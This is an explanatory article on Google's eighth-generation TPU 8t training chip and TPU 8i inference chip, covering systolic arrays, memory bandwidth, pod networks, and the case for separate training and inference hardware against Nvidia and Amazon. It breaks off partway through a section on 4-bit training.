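# Google's eighth-generation TPUs: the TPU 8t training chip, the TPU 8i inference chip and the challenge to Nvidia

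## What a TPU is, and how training differs from inference

On April 22, 2026, at its Cloud Next conference, Google announced two eighth-generation Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips it designs for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. TPU 8t is for training, in which a developer sets a model's parameters by repeated passes over data, and TPU 8i is for inference, in which the finished model produces output. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, wrote in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that each chip can run various workloads but that specialization makes both much more efficient. According to Khaleej Times' *Google unveils latest chips for powering AI, digital agents* (2026), Google also builds its own chips to depend less on Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) dominate the market.

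*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) traces the program to 2013. Google's engineers had calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need to double its data centers to run the speech recognition. They designed and installed the first TPU in 15 months. From 2015 it handled inference only, and Google bought GPUs for training. Later generations could also train models, and some came in a larger and a smaller design. Google also connected more chips into each machine. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports 256 chips with TPU v2, 1,024 with v3 and 4,096 with v4. The seventh generation, Ironwood, reached 9,216 chips and is the one Google compares the new chips against.

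### How the chip works

A neural network consists of layers, and most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication. Each layer takes a list of numbers as input and has a table of parameters, also called weights. To compute each output number, the processor multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. In a language model, the inputs represent tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that software splits the text into.

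The core of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of small circuits, or cells, that each multiply and add and are wired directly to their neighbors. Ironwood's grid has 256 rows and 256 columns, or 65,536 cells, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. The chip first loads a block of weights into the grid, one to a cell, and the weights stay there. The inputs then enter from the left edge, each row a moment after the row above. Each cell multiplies its input by its weight, adds the sum arriving from the cell above, and passes the result down. It also passes the input to the cell on its right. For example, if the inputs are 3 and 5 and a column of two cells holds the weights 2 and 4, the upper cell computes 6 and passes it down. The lower cell computes 20 and adds the 6, and 26 leaves the grid at the bottom.

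No number goes back to memory between the left edge and the bottom edge. This saves energy because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than the arithmetic does, as Jouppi and colleagues explain in their 2017 paper. But a systolic array can only run operations in which the data always move in the same pattern, as *TPU Deep Dive* explains. It is perfectly suited to matrix multiplication but poorly suited to data that are mostly zeros. A matrix smaller than the grid leaves part of the grid idle.

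A vector unit beside the array does the work that is not matrix multiplication, such as turning a layer's raw scores into probabilities. A scalar unit handles control and calculates memory addresses. The chip uses two kinds of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the weights, is made of stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. SRAM, which Google calls Vmem, is much smaller and faster and sits on the processor chip itself. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google's online book on scaling language models, puts the bandwidth between SRAM and the array at about 22 times that of HBM. A TPU copies blocks of weights and inputs from HBM to SRAM and then into the array. It copies the next block while the array is still working on the current one, so the array can run without stopping as long as the copying keeps pace.

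Most processors leave such copying to a cache, a memory whose circuits automatically keep recently used data at hand. On a TPU, software manages the SRAM. Google's compiler, XLA, translates a model's code into instructions for the chip and plans the movement of data before the program runs. Programmers can write parts of the plan by hand to gain speed. The first TPU had no cache and none of the circuits that other processors use to reorder instructions as a program runs. Control logic took up just 2% of its area, and its running times were predictable, which suited services with strict limits on response time. This approach works less well when a program's steps depend on the data, because they can't be fully planned in advance.

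A GPU splits its work among many more independent units than a TPU does. Nvidia's H100 has 132 multiprocessors with four parts each, for a total of 528 units, according to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026). Ironwood has two large cores. Each H100 multiprocessor keeps up to 64 groups of threads ready, and when one group has to wait for memory, a hardware scheduler switches to another. A TPU instead hides memory delays by copying data on a schedule planned in advance. The GPU's approach is more flexible but requires more control circuitry.

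Google and Nvidia both now sell matrix multipliers with fast memory attached. They differ in how finely they divide the chip and in how much they leave to the compiler. Google Cloud's documentation overstates the contrast. It describes a GPU as a general-purpose processor with 2,500 to 5,000 arithmetic units that has to fetch its operands for every calculation. Nvidia's H100 has about 16,000 such units, but does most of its arithmetic in dedicated matrix units. These deliver 990 trillion operations a second, compared with 66 trillion from the other units.

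### Number formats and the Ironwood baseline

A processor can store numbers in formats of different sizes, such as BF16 (16 bits), FP8 (8 bits) and FP4 (4 bits). Halving the number of bits halves the memory each weight takes up and allows faster arithmetic. According to the 2017 TPU paper, multiplying 8-bit integers takes about a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but TPUs limit the loss by adding up the products in a 32-bit format.

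A peak speed means little without its number format. When Google introduced Ironwood in 2025, it claimed that a full system had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* pointed out that El Capitan's figure was for 64-bit numbers and Google's for 8-bit ones. Google quotes the eighth generation's peak speeds in FP4, so comparisons with other systems need the same care.

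| Ironwood (TPU v7) | |
|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic per chip, FP8 | 4.6 PFLOPS (4,614 trillion operations a second) |
| Peak arithmetic per chip, BF16 | 2.3 PFLOPS |
| HBM per chip | 192 GB |
| HBM bandwidth per chip | about 7.4 TB/s |
| SRAM (Vmem) per chip | 128 MB |
| Direct links to other TPUs, per chip | 1.2 TB/s, both directions together |
| Chips per pod | 9,216 |
| Peak arithmetic per pod, FP8 | 42.5 EFLOPS |

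A PFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second, and an EFLOPS is a thousand times that. A pod is a set of TPUs that Google joins by direct links. Most of the figures come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, and the pod total is the chip's FP8 speed times 9,216. The SRAM figure is inferred from Vahdat's statement that TPU 8i has 384 MB, three times as much as the previous generation.

The arithmetic speed and the HBM bandwidth are the two lines of the table that matter most for what follows. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of operations the chip can perform in the time it takes to move one byte, which for Ironwood is about 313 in BF16 and 625 in FP8. Every program has a similar ratio, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Arithmetic limits the program's speed if its ratio is above the chip's, while a lower ratio leaves the multipliers waiting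 for data part of the time. Training has a ratio above the chip's, and decoding has one below it.

### One training step

A language model learns by predicting the next token of existing text. One step of training goes like this:

1. Each chip, or each group of chips that shares a copy of the model, receives its part of a batch of text, often thousands of tokens.
2. In the forward pass, the chip takes all these tokens through the layers together. At every position the model produces a probability for each possible next token. The text already exists, so no position has to wait for the one before it.
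3. The chip compares the probabilities with the tokens that really came next and computes the error.
4. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for each weight, meaning how the error would change if that weight changed a little.
5. The chips add up their gradients, so that all of them have the total for the whole batch.
6. They adjust the weights and begin the next batch.

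In the forward pass, multiplying the inputs for 8,192 tokens by an 8,192 by 8,192 table of BF16 weights takes about 1.1 trillion operations, which Ironwood can do in 0.48 milliseconds at peak speed. Reading the weights and inputs and writing the outputs moves about 400 million bytes, which takes 0.055 milliseconds. That is about 2,700 operations per byte moved, almost nine times the ratio needed to keep the chip busy. The margin grows with matrix size, because doubling the sides of the matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four.

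So more multipliers make training faster, up to a point. In production, a large language model on TPU v4 trained at about 60% of the chips' peak speed on average, according to the 2023 paper by Jouppi and colleagues. That is high for a machine of thousands of chips, but it leaves 40% unused, and much of the effort in designing a training system goes into communication between chips.

### How the chips in a pod exchange data

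Adding up the gradients in step 5 is a collective, an operation in which many chips combine or exchange data. It is an all-reduce, in which every chip contributes numbers and receives the sum. Chips connected in a ring can do this by sending data only to their neighbors. Each chip passes a piece of its gradients to the next, which adds its own and passes the sum on. Once every piece has gone around the ring, a second pass sends the totals to every chip. All the links work at the same time, and each message travels only a short distance.

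Google builds its larger pods around this pattern. Each chip links directly to six neighbors (left, right, front, back, above and below) through what Google calls the inter-chip interconnect (ICI). The last chip in each row connects back to the first to form a ring, which makes the whole network a 3D torus. Closing the rings roughly halves the longest distance a message has to travel. Engineers can also divide the work differently along each direction. Chips along one direction hold copies of the model and work on different text, while chips along the others split up the layers or the matrices within a layer, because many models are too large for one chip's memory.

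The GPUs in an Nvidia system connect through switches, so any GPU can reach any other in a single hop. *How to Think About TPUs* counts this as an advantage for GPUs, but describes TPUs as far cheaper and simpler to wire because the number of links per chip stays the same however large the pod grows.

A torus pod is built from cubes of 4 by 4 by 4 chips, and an Ironwood pod of 9,216 chips contains 144 cubes. Copper cables connect the chips within a cube. Optical fibers run from the cube's faces to optical circuit switches, where tiny movable mirrors send light from one fiber into another. Google can turn the mirrors in milliseconds to change which cubes are directly connected, without moving any cables. A job that needs 256 chips can use any four healthy cubes in the building, and if part of the machine fails, the operators can switch in another cube. This is especially important in training,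 where thousands of chips work in lockstep and one failure can stop them all. On TPU v4, the optical system made up less than 5% of the cost and less than 3% of the power.

### One decoding step

Inference begins with a phase that looks much like training. The user's prompt already exists, so the chip can process all its tokens together. Engineers call this prefill, and arithmetic often limits it too. Then comes decoding, in which the model produces its answer one token at a time:

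1. The chip takes the newest token and turns it into a list of numbers.
2. In each layer it reads the weights from memory and computes, among other things, two lists called a key and a value, through which later tokens can refer back to this one. It stores them in the KV cache, which holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens.
3. It reads the cache for the whole conversation so far, to work out which earlier tokens bear on the next one.
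4. The chips that share the layer combine their partial results before any of them can go on.
5. After the last layer the model has a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, and the process starts again.

A standard decoder generates a sequence one token at a time because each token depends on the one before it. With the same table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights but one token instead of 8,192, Ironwood takes 0.06 microseconds to do the arithmetic and 18 microseconds to read the weights. The multipliers are busy for about 0.3% of the time, so doubling their number would barely speed up the work.

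The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, so that the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them. With 32 users the table above yields 32 operations per byte, and with a little over 300 the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights. But this helps only with the weights. *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research institute imec, notes that each user has a separate KV cache, so batching doesn't let users share those reads. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculated that one user with a context of 64,000 tokens needs 15.75 GB of cache on Llama 3 405B, an open model from Meta. For 32 such users the caches take up 504 GB, more than the model's weights. Even with 32 users, they found only about 42 operations per byte for this model and 90 for DeepSeek-V3, against the 625 that Ironwood could perform in FP8.

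Memory bandwidth thus sets a minimum time for each token. *How to Think About TPUs* gives the example of a model with 200 billion parameters in BF16 on 32 TPU v4 chips. Each chip holds 12.5 GB of weights and takes about 10 milliseconds to read them, so no user can get more than about 100 tokens a second. Ironwood's faster memory would cut the 10 milliseconds to 1.7. Keeping the data in SRAM would help far more, but the SRAM's 128 MB is less than a hundredth of the size of that one Llama user's cache.

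Spreading the model over more chips also shortens the reading, since each chip then has less to read. The trouble is step 4. Davies and colleagues put the time for one token as follows:

time per token = the longer of (arithmetic, memory reads) + waiting for other chips

Arithmetic and reading can overlap, so each step takes as long as the slower of the two, plus the waiting. They assume three collectives per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips take part. If the model with 200 billion parameters has 100 layers, waiting adds 0.45 milliseconds to every token. On 32 Ironwood chips, reading takes 1.7 milliseconds, so the wait is tolerable and a user could get about 470 tokens a second. On 128 chips, reading takes only 0.42 milliseconds, but the wait is still 0.45. Four times the chips therefore give not quite two and a half times the speed, and more than half of each step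 is spent waiting.

These are calculations, not measurements, and they leave out the KV cache and software delays. Davies and colleagues work at Nvidia, but researchers at Google reached much the same view. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) name memory and the delay between chips as the two problems of decoding. They argue that training sends large messages, so its networks need bandwidth (the amount of data carried per second), while decoding sends small messages very often, so how soon each one arrives matters more. They also expect the memory problem to get worse. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold.

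Mixture of experts (MoE), a change in the design of language models, has added to both difficulties. An MoE layer contains many smaller networks, called experts (256 in DeepSeek-V3), and sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore grow much larger while the arithmetic per token rises only modestly, which helps in training. In inference, all the experts must still be held in memory, usually spread over many chips. Every chip must send its tokens to the chips that hold the right experts and then get the results back. Since any token may need any expert, this is an all-to-all, a collective in which each chip sends different data to every other chip.

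A torus handles an all-to-all much less well than an all-reduce, because most messages have to pass through several other chips and they crowd the links in the middle of the machine. For TPU v4, Google rewired some of the links into a "twisted" torus, which raised all-to-all throughput by 31% to 63%, depending on the shape of the system. In the eighth generation, Google kept the torus for TPU 8t but gave TPU 8i a different network, Boardfly, in which a message crosses fewer links (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

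## Why Google made separate training and inference chips

Google made its case for two chips in its launch posts of April 2026 and in an August talk at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. The argument rests on three premises:

1. Training and inference now need different hardware.
2. A chip built for both carries circuits that sit idle in each job.
3. Demand is large enough to pay for two designs.

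If all three premises hold, Google gets more work from two specialized chips than from spending the same money on one general design. Google's headline figures don't test this, because they compare the new chips with Ironwood. Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar for TPU 8t, and up to 80% more inference performance per dollar for TPU 8i. A single eighth-generation chip would presumably have beaten Ironwood too, and Google has not said by how much, so the premises need to be checked separately.

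### Do the two workloads need different hardware?

According to Google Cloud's *8th generation TPUs*, the requirements of training and inference "have diverged sharply". The specifications in the table show how differently Google designed the two chips in response. The last three rows are ratios of Google's published figures.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic, FP4 | 4.6 PFLOPS | 12.6 PFLOPS | 10.1 PFLOPS |
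| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7.4 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak operations per byte of HBM traffic | about 625 | about 1,930 | about 1,170 |
| SRAM per PFLOPS | about 28 MB | about 10 MB | about 38 MB |
| HBM per PFLOPS | about 42 GB | about 17 GB | about 29 GB |

Ironwood's entry is its FP8 speed, because it has no faster circuits for 4-bit numbers, as XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* points out.

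The differences between the new chips fit Google's argument. For each unit of arithmetic, TPU 8i has almost four times as much SRAM as TPU 8t and about two-thirds more HBM. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Google's speaker showed the audience two unnamed chips, a smaller one with six stacks of HBM and a larger one with eight, and asked which was for inference; the answer was the larger one. The stacks seem to be the same on both chips, since 216 GB over six stacks and 288 GB over eight both come to 36 GB per stack.

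TPU 8t would decode at about 76% of TPU 8i's speed, because memory bandwidth would limit both chips. Davies and colleagues found that decoding with DeepSeek-V3 and 32 users takes about 90 operations per byte. Storing everything in 4 bits instead of 8 would at most double that to 180, still far below either chip's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. A large matrix multiplication in training takes more operations per byte than either chip's ratio, so arithmetic speed would be the limit, and TPU 8i would reach 80% of TPU 8t's speed in FP4.

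A loss of 20% to 24% matters to a company that buys hundreds of thousands of chips, but it is hardly a sharp divergence. The chips differ more in their SRAM and networks, which these estimates leave out. Both chips have the same bandwidth to their neighbors, but a TPU 8t torus joins up to 9,600 chips and a TPU 8i Boardfly network up to 1,152. The SRAM and network differences matter most when a service has to answer quickly, because batches are then small and waiting takes up more of every step. The Hot Chips speaker showed the cost of inference rising steeply as the permitted delay shrinks. Google's 80% claim for TPU 8i is also about serving large mixture-of-experts models at low latency.

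The comparison also depends on the number format. *Google's TPU Strategy Offers a Clearer View of the Next AI Bottleneck* (Bajarin, 2026) reports a launch slide that listed a TPU 8i pod at 11.6 EFLOPS in FP8. Divided among 1,152 chips, that is 10.1 PFLOPS each, the same figure that Gupta and Mugazambi give for FP4. Either one of the labels is wrong or TPU 8i runs both formats at the same speed. TPU 8t runs twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8, which implies about 6.3 PFLOPS in FP8. If both labels are right, the inference chip is faster in FP8 and performs more operations per byte (about 1,170 against 965). It would keep its lead in SRAM per PFLOPS but lose its lead in HBM per PFLOPS. The contrast in the table would then hold only for work that can use 4-bit numbers, which excludes much of training.

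The comparison with Ironwood, TPU 8i's predecessor, also fits poorly with Google's account. TPU 8i has less HBM per PFLOPS than Ironwood, and its memory bandwidth rose by only 17% while its peak arithmetic more than doubled. A design based purely on the premise that decoding needs memory more than arithmetic would have favored memory. Google may have added the arithmetic because TPU 8i also has to handle prefill, which often needs it.

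### How much silicon would sit idle?

At Hot Chips, Google said it made separate chips because of dark silicon, engineers' term for the unused parts of a chip. Those idle circuits take up area and part of the power budget.

One candidate is the SparseCore, a small processor that Google added to TPUs for recommendation models, which look up scattered entries in very large tables. TPU 8t keeps it, but TPU 8i replaces Ironwood's four SparseCores with a single unit that combines results from different cores. The saving can't be large, because SparseCores account for about 5% of a chip's area and 5% of its power, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes SparseCores helping with collectives and part of decoding, so they weren't entirely idle in inference.

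Memory is a better example. A single chip that matched both new ones would need the arithmetic of TPU 8t and the eight HBM stacks and 384 MB of SRAM of TPU 8i. Every chip in a training pod would then carry two more stacks and 256 MB more SRAM than Google thought worth paying for in a training chip. Leaving SRAM underused is costly because it has shrunk more slowly than other circuits. McLellan (2021), in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs*, cites a calculation by Google's engineers that 7-nanometer SRAM was about five times less dense than it would have been with ideal scaling from 65 nanometers.

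During decoding, the idle parts are mostly the multipliers. At 180 operations per byte, TPU 8t would use about 9% of its peak arithmetic and TPU 8i about 15%. Specialization has reduced the waste, but most of it remains. Google also did not remove everything related to inference from the training chip. Gupta and Mugazambi list an "LLM Decoder Engine" among TPU 8t's special features but don't explain what it does.

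The premise is sound, but nobody outside Google can say how much area a combined chip would have wasted, because the company has not published the area of each part of the two chips.

### Can demand pay for two designs?

A second design adds a fixed cost, and each chip built to it brings a saving. Splitting pays once

number of chips > extra design cost ÷ saving per chip

Google has not published either figure on the right. For illustration only, if the second design cost $1 billion and saved $2,000 over each chip's life, Google would break even at 500,000 chips.

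TPU orders are that large. Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, about 400,000 bought outright and 600,000 rented, according to SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026). In November, Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026) counted nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. Google also uses TPUs itself. Bajarin points to Search, Gemini and Google's productivity software, which must run models constantly, and argues that Google can spread the cost of a design over these products and its cloud business.

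This is good evidence of demand for TPUs in general, but weaker evidence of how that demand divides between training and inference. SemiAnalysis says Anthropic uses its TPUs mainly for training. Still, if the total runs into the millions, even a minority share for inference could cover the cost of designing a separate chip. Google also takes less risk than Nvidia would with a specialized design. XPU.pub notes that Google's inference hardware has to support only a few production workloads, whereas Nvidia must satisfy many different buyers.

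### Is this the first time?

Google's fourth-generation TPUs already included one chip for training and another for inference, and its first TPU could only do inference. Several news reports still called the eighth-generation split a first, including Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* also wrongly described every previous generation as "a unified chip used for both training and inference".

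Google explained the earlier split in a 2021 paper, *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*. In a passage quoted by Vengineer (2021) in *Google TPU v4i、Inference Onlyチップ*, Google wrote that it deployed "the single core TPUv4i for inference and the dual core TPUv4" for training. TPUv4i went into service in 2020. One of the ten lessons was that inference chips need air cooling. Google wanted to install them in data centers around the world, and liquid cooling made economic sense only for several adjacent racks of TPUs, which training machines filled anyway. The 450-watt TPU v3 therefore used liquid cooling, while air cooling was enough for the 175-watt TPUv4i.

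TPUv4i differed from TPU v4 in more than its cooling. It had half as many cores (one instead of two), matrix units (four instead of eight) and HBM stacks (two instead of four), so both chips had the same number of multipliers per stack. TPUv4i chips were connected in rings of four, while TPU v4 systems scaled to 4,096 chips.

The fifth generation also had two chips, v5e and v5p, but Google offered v5e for both training and inference. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes v5e as the cheaper version and v5p as the faster one, which Google used to train its Gemini models. The sixth generation, Trillium, leaned toward inference, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Ironwood served both purposes, and Google built it into pods of 256 chips for inference and 9,216 for training. SiliconANGLE (2026) says Google pitched Ironwood as a single flagship for the "inference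 era", while Jouppi and colleagues count it among Google's training supercomputers.

According to ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk, Google roughly alternated between training and inference chips until 2026, when it made both. However, v5e and v5p both came out in 2023. Google's own claim to a first, in Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, is narrower and refers to four TPU systems in a single year, counting the two it added in November.

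In April 2026, Google for the first time announced a training chip and an inference chip together, both for large liquid-cooled systems. The 2020 inference chip was the small, simple one that Google could install almost anywhere. The new inference chip is larger than the training chip, has more memory, and works in pods with their own network. The cooling problem that helped justify the first split was not a reason for the second.

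### Objections to the split

When demand shifts from training to inference, a company with one kind of chip can reassign all of it, but a company with two kinds may have too many of one and too few of the other. Google's answer, as Vahdat wrote at the launch, is that both of its chips can run either kind of work. Suppose an operator has 50 chips of each kind and suddenly needs the output of 60 inference chips and 40 training chips. If the chips weren't interchangeable, the operator would be ten inference chips short. But if TPU 8t decodes at 76% of TPU 8i's speed, as the estimates above suggest, about 13 training chips could fill that gap. That would leave 37 for a training load that needs 40, so the operator would be short three training chips instead of ten inference chips.

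That example leaves out the networks, which make it easier to use training chips for inference than the reverse. A TPU 8t pod can serve models, though with somewhat longer delays, and Google Cloud now sells a related system, TPU 8tx, for confidential inference. A very large training run on TPU 8i would have to send more of its traffic over the slower data center network, because TPU 8i pods have about an eighth as many chips. An operator unsure of its future needs would therefore be safer with too many training chips than too many inference chips.

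Reinforcement learning mixes the two workloads, so neither chip suits the whole loop. The model generates many answers to a set of tasks, which is decoding, and a program or another model scores them. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely, and the updated model generates new answers.

Gupta and Mugazambi assign TPU 8t to pre-training, the initial learning from large amounts of text, and TPU 8i to serving and to post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Post-training is also training, so the division isn't strictly between training and inference. Using TPU 8i for reinforcement learning makes sense if writing answers takes up most of the time. An operator could also use both chips, with TPU 8i writing answers and TPU 8t updating the weights. Moving the weights would take little time. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 TB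 in an 8-bit format, and if 1,000 chips each received a thousandth of it at 100 gigabits a second, the rate of Ironwood's data center network, the transfer would take 0.08 seconds. Keeping both groups of chips busy is harder. If each group waits for the other to finish, half the hardware may be idle at any moment. The TPU 8t chips can avoid this by training on answers from a slightly older version of the model, but learning may then become less stable.

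The hardest objection to answer is that AI can change faster than a chip can be built. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that designing, manufacturing and installing a chip takes two to three years. Google published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and 15 months later it accounted for 21% of the company's production workload. Its share in 2026 is 74%. Recurrent networks, an older design for language, have almost disappeared over the same period. Vahdat answers that Google foresaw the growth of inference several years ago. It did, but predicting that demand will grow is easier than predicting what kind of memory and network future models will need.

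Jouppi and colleagues show that the basic layout of TPU v2, from 2017, survived through Ironwood even though the models changed completely. Google also reused the SparseCore for collectives when recommendation models became less dominant. This history offers some reassurance, but those designs were general, and TPU 8i is more specialized. Google sized its SRAM for the KV caches of current reasoning models and chose its network for mixture-of-experts models. If later models need much less cache or send less data between chips, the extra hardware will be worth less, a risk that a single general chip would have spread.

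### What other companies chose

Amazon once divided its chips between training and inference, as Google does now. It introduced Inferentia for inference and later Trainium for training, but today it promotes Trainium for both. Anthropic trains models on Trainium, which contradicts ServeTheHome's claim that Google is unique among the large cloud companies because the others design only inference chips and buy standard hardware for training. The claim fits Microsoft better, since it presented its Maia 200 in January 2026 as an inference accelerator.

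Nvidia's GPUs handle both training and inference, and the company has added specialized chips for stages within inference. In 2025 it announced Rubin CPX, a processor for prefill. It also licensed technology from Groq, whose chips keep a model's weights in SRAM to speed up decoding, and in 2026 it added Groq-based racks to its Vera Rubin systems. Separating prefill from decoding makes good technical sense because prefill's hardware use is closer to that of training than to that of decoding.

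Burke (2026), in *Google Splits Its TPU Line to Enter the Era of Agentic Silicon*, sees Google's decision as a sign that specialization has reached a tipping point. Amazon's return to one chip for both training and inference suggests that the industry hasn't settled the matter. The division of work between Google's two chips may also change. SemiAnalysis lists separating prefill from decoding among the next tasks for the software that outside customers use to run models on TPUs. Once that works, an operator could try running prefill on TPU 8t, which has the higher peak speed in FP4, and only decoding on TPU 8i.

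## TPU 8t: the training chip and its 9,600-chip superpod

TPU 8t performs up to 12.6 PFLOPS in FP4. It has 128 MB of SRAM and 216 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 6,528 GB/s. Google connects up to 9,600 of the chips in what it calls a superpod. In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud still listed TPU 8t as "coming soon", so the rest of this section relies on Google's specifications and outsiders' inferences from them, not on measurements.

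### Inside the chip

ServeTheHome reported from Hot Chips that Google's block diagram of the chip looks much like those of earlier TPUs, with only a few changes for training. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, the package holds one compute die and one I/O die, with the HBM stacks beside them. heise online counted four stacks, but Google's speaker said there were six, which fits the memory capacity better.

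According to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*, the compute die has a single TensorCore, Google's name for a large core with its own matrix, vector and scalar units. Ironwood has two. Jouppi and colleagues defend large cores by citing the supercomputer designer Seymour Cray, who asked whether people would rather plow a field with two strong oxen or 1,024 chickens.

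| | Ironwood | TPU 8t |
|---|---|---|
| TensorCores | 2 | 1 |
| Peak arithmetic, FP4 | 4.6 PFLOPS | 12.6 PFLOPS |
| SRAM per TensorCore | 64 MB | 128 MB |
| HBM stacks | 8 | 6 |
| HBM per stack | 24 GB | 36 GB |
| HBM bandwidth per stack | 0.92 TB/s | 1.09 TB/s |
| HBM bandwidth per chip | 7.4 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s |
| Direct links to other TPUs, both directions together | 1.2 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s |
| Host processor | x86 | Google Axion (Arm) |

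The per-stack figures are the chip totals divided by the number of stacks. Ironwood's SRAM figure comes from the *TPU Hardware Reference* in the documentation for JAX, the library in which Google's programmers write much of their model code. TPU 8t has the same total SRAM as Ironwood, but its single core has all of it. That core can therefore hold larger blocks of a matrix, which lets it do more arithmetic with each byte it fetches from HBM.

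A systolic array moves data on a fixed schedule, so it can't skip individual zeros. StorageReview explains that the compiler can leave out a block of weights only if all of them are zero. Nvidia's matrix units can skip two weights in every four, and Amazon added a circuit to its recent Trainium chips that unpacks compressed weights before they enter the array. Google chose neither approach, so a model with scattered zeros runs no faster on TPU 8t than one without.

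### Why the memory bandwidth fell

TPU 8t has 12.5% more HBM than Ironwood but about 11% less bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* cites the trade publication The Next Platform, which says Google runs slower memory to improve yield and lower the cost of each chip.

The figures per stack don't support the first half of that, because each of TPU 8t's stacks delivers about 18% more bandwidth than one of Ironwood's. Total bandwidth fell because Google went from eight stacks to six, and capacity rose because each stack holds 50% more. Google may well have passed over the fastest HBM on the market, and saving money is a likely reason to use fewer stacks.

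How much this limits performance depends on the size of the matrices. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations. With 4-bit inputs and a 16-bit result, the chip has to move at least 3n² bytes, which gives at most 2n/3 operations per byte. TPU 8t needs about 1,930 operations per byte to keep its multipliers busy in FP4, so n has to be at least about 2,900. On Ironwood in BF16, the minimum n was about 940. The 8,192 by 8,192 matrices in the earlier example still exceed the minimum, but by a factor of 2.8 instead of almost nine on Ironwood.

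Large models have large matrices, so most of their training remains limited by arithmetic. But steps that do little arithmetic, such as adjusting the weights after each batch, take about 13% longer on TPU 8t than on Ironwood for the same number of bytes.

### Vector work alongside matrix work

The vector unit does work between matrix multiplications, such as rescaling numbers and rounding them to fewer bits. When the multipliers get faster and this work doesn't, it takes up a larger share of the total time.

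If a layer on Ironwood hypothetically needed 100 microseconds of matrix work followed by 20 of vector work, making the matrix work 2.7 times as fast would cut the total from 120 microseconds to 57, making the layer 2.1 times as fast. If the vector unit could also do its work while the matrix work was running, the layer would take 37 microseconds.

Gupta and Mugazambi say that TPU 8t's vector unit has grown more in proportion to its matrix unit, so more of this work can overlap. Compilers generally create this overlap by cutting a large multiplication into blocks, so that the vector unit can process finished blocks while the matrix unit computes the next ones. Google has not said how much larger the vector unit is or how much vector work still delays the matrix unit. FP4 also adds to the load, because the chip has to round numbers to four bits before multiplying them.

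### The SparseCore

The SparseCore handles work in which the data determine which memory addresses the chip needs. A recommendation model that ranks YouTube videos, for example, keeps a list of numbers for every user and every video, in tables that can range from hundreds of gigabytes to a petabyte. For each prediction, it fetches a few entries from scattered places and combines them. This involves so little matrix multiplication that the systolic array would be almost idle. The SparseCore has circuits that collect the entries, combine them and remove duplicate requests. If a thousand users in a batch have watched the same video, the chip needs to fetch its entry only once.

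Mixture-of-experts models have given the SparseCore a second use, because sending tokens to experts is also a matter of sorting and collecting. StorageReview describes the sequence:

1. The model scores every expert for each token, and the SparseCore sorts the scores to find the best few.
2. It groups the tokens by expert.
3. The chips send the tokens to wherever their experts are.
4. The experts' matrix multiplications run on the systolic arrays.
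5. The chips send the results back, and the SparseCore puts them in their original order and adds them up.

The number of tokens for each expert changes at every step, so JAX offers a "ragged" all-to-all, in which each chip can send a different amount of data to each of the others. The compiler schedules this exchange together with the experts' arithmetic.

Gupta and Mugazambi say the SparseCore also handles some collectives, including all-gathers, in which every chip ends up with a copy of the data held by all the others. The array can keep multiplying meanwhile. This is a better reason than table lookups to keep the SparseCore in a chip for training language models, since most of them have no giant lookup tables.

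### Training with 4-bit numbers

The most common 4-bit format can represent only 15 values: zero, and 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with either sign. Software extends the range by giving each block of numbers a shared scale factor, but the steps between neighboring values remain coarse. Training makes many small adjustments, and rounding would erase most of them.

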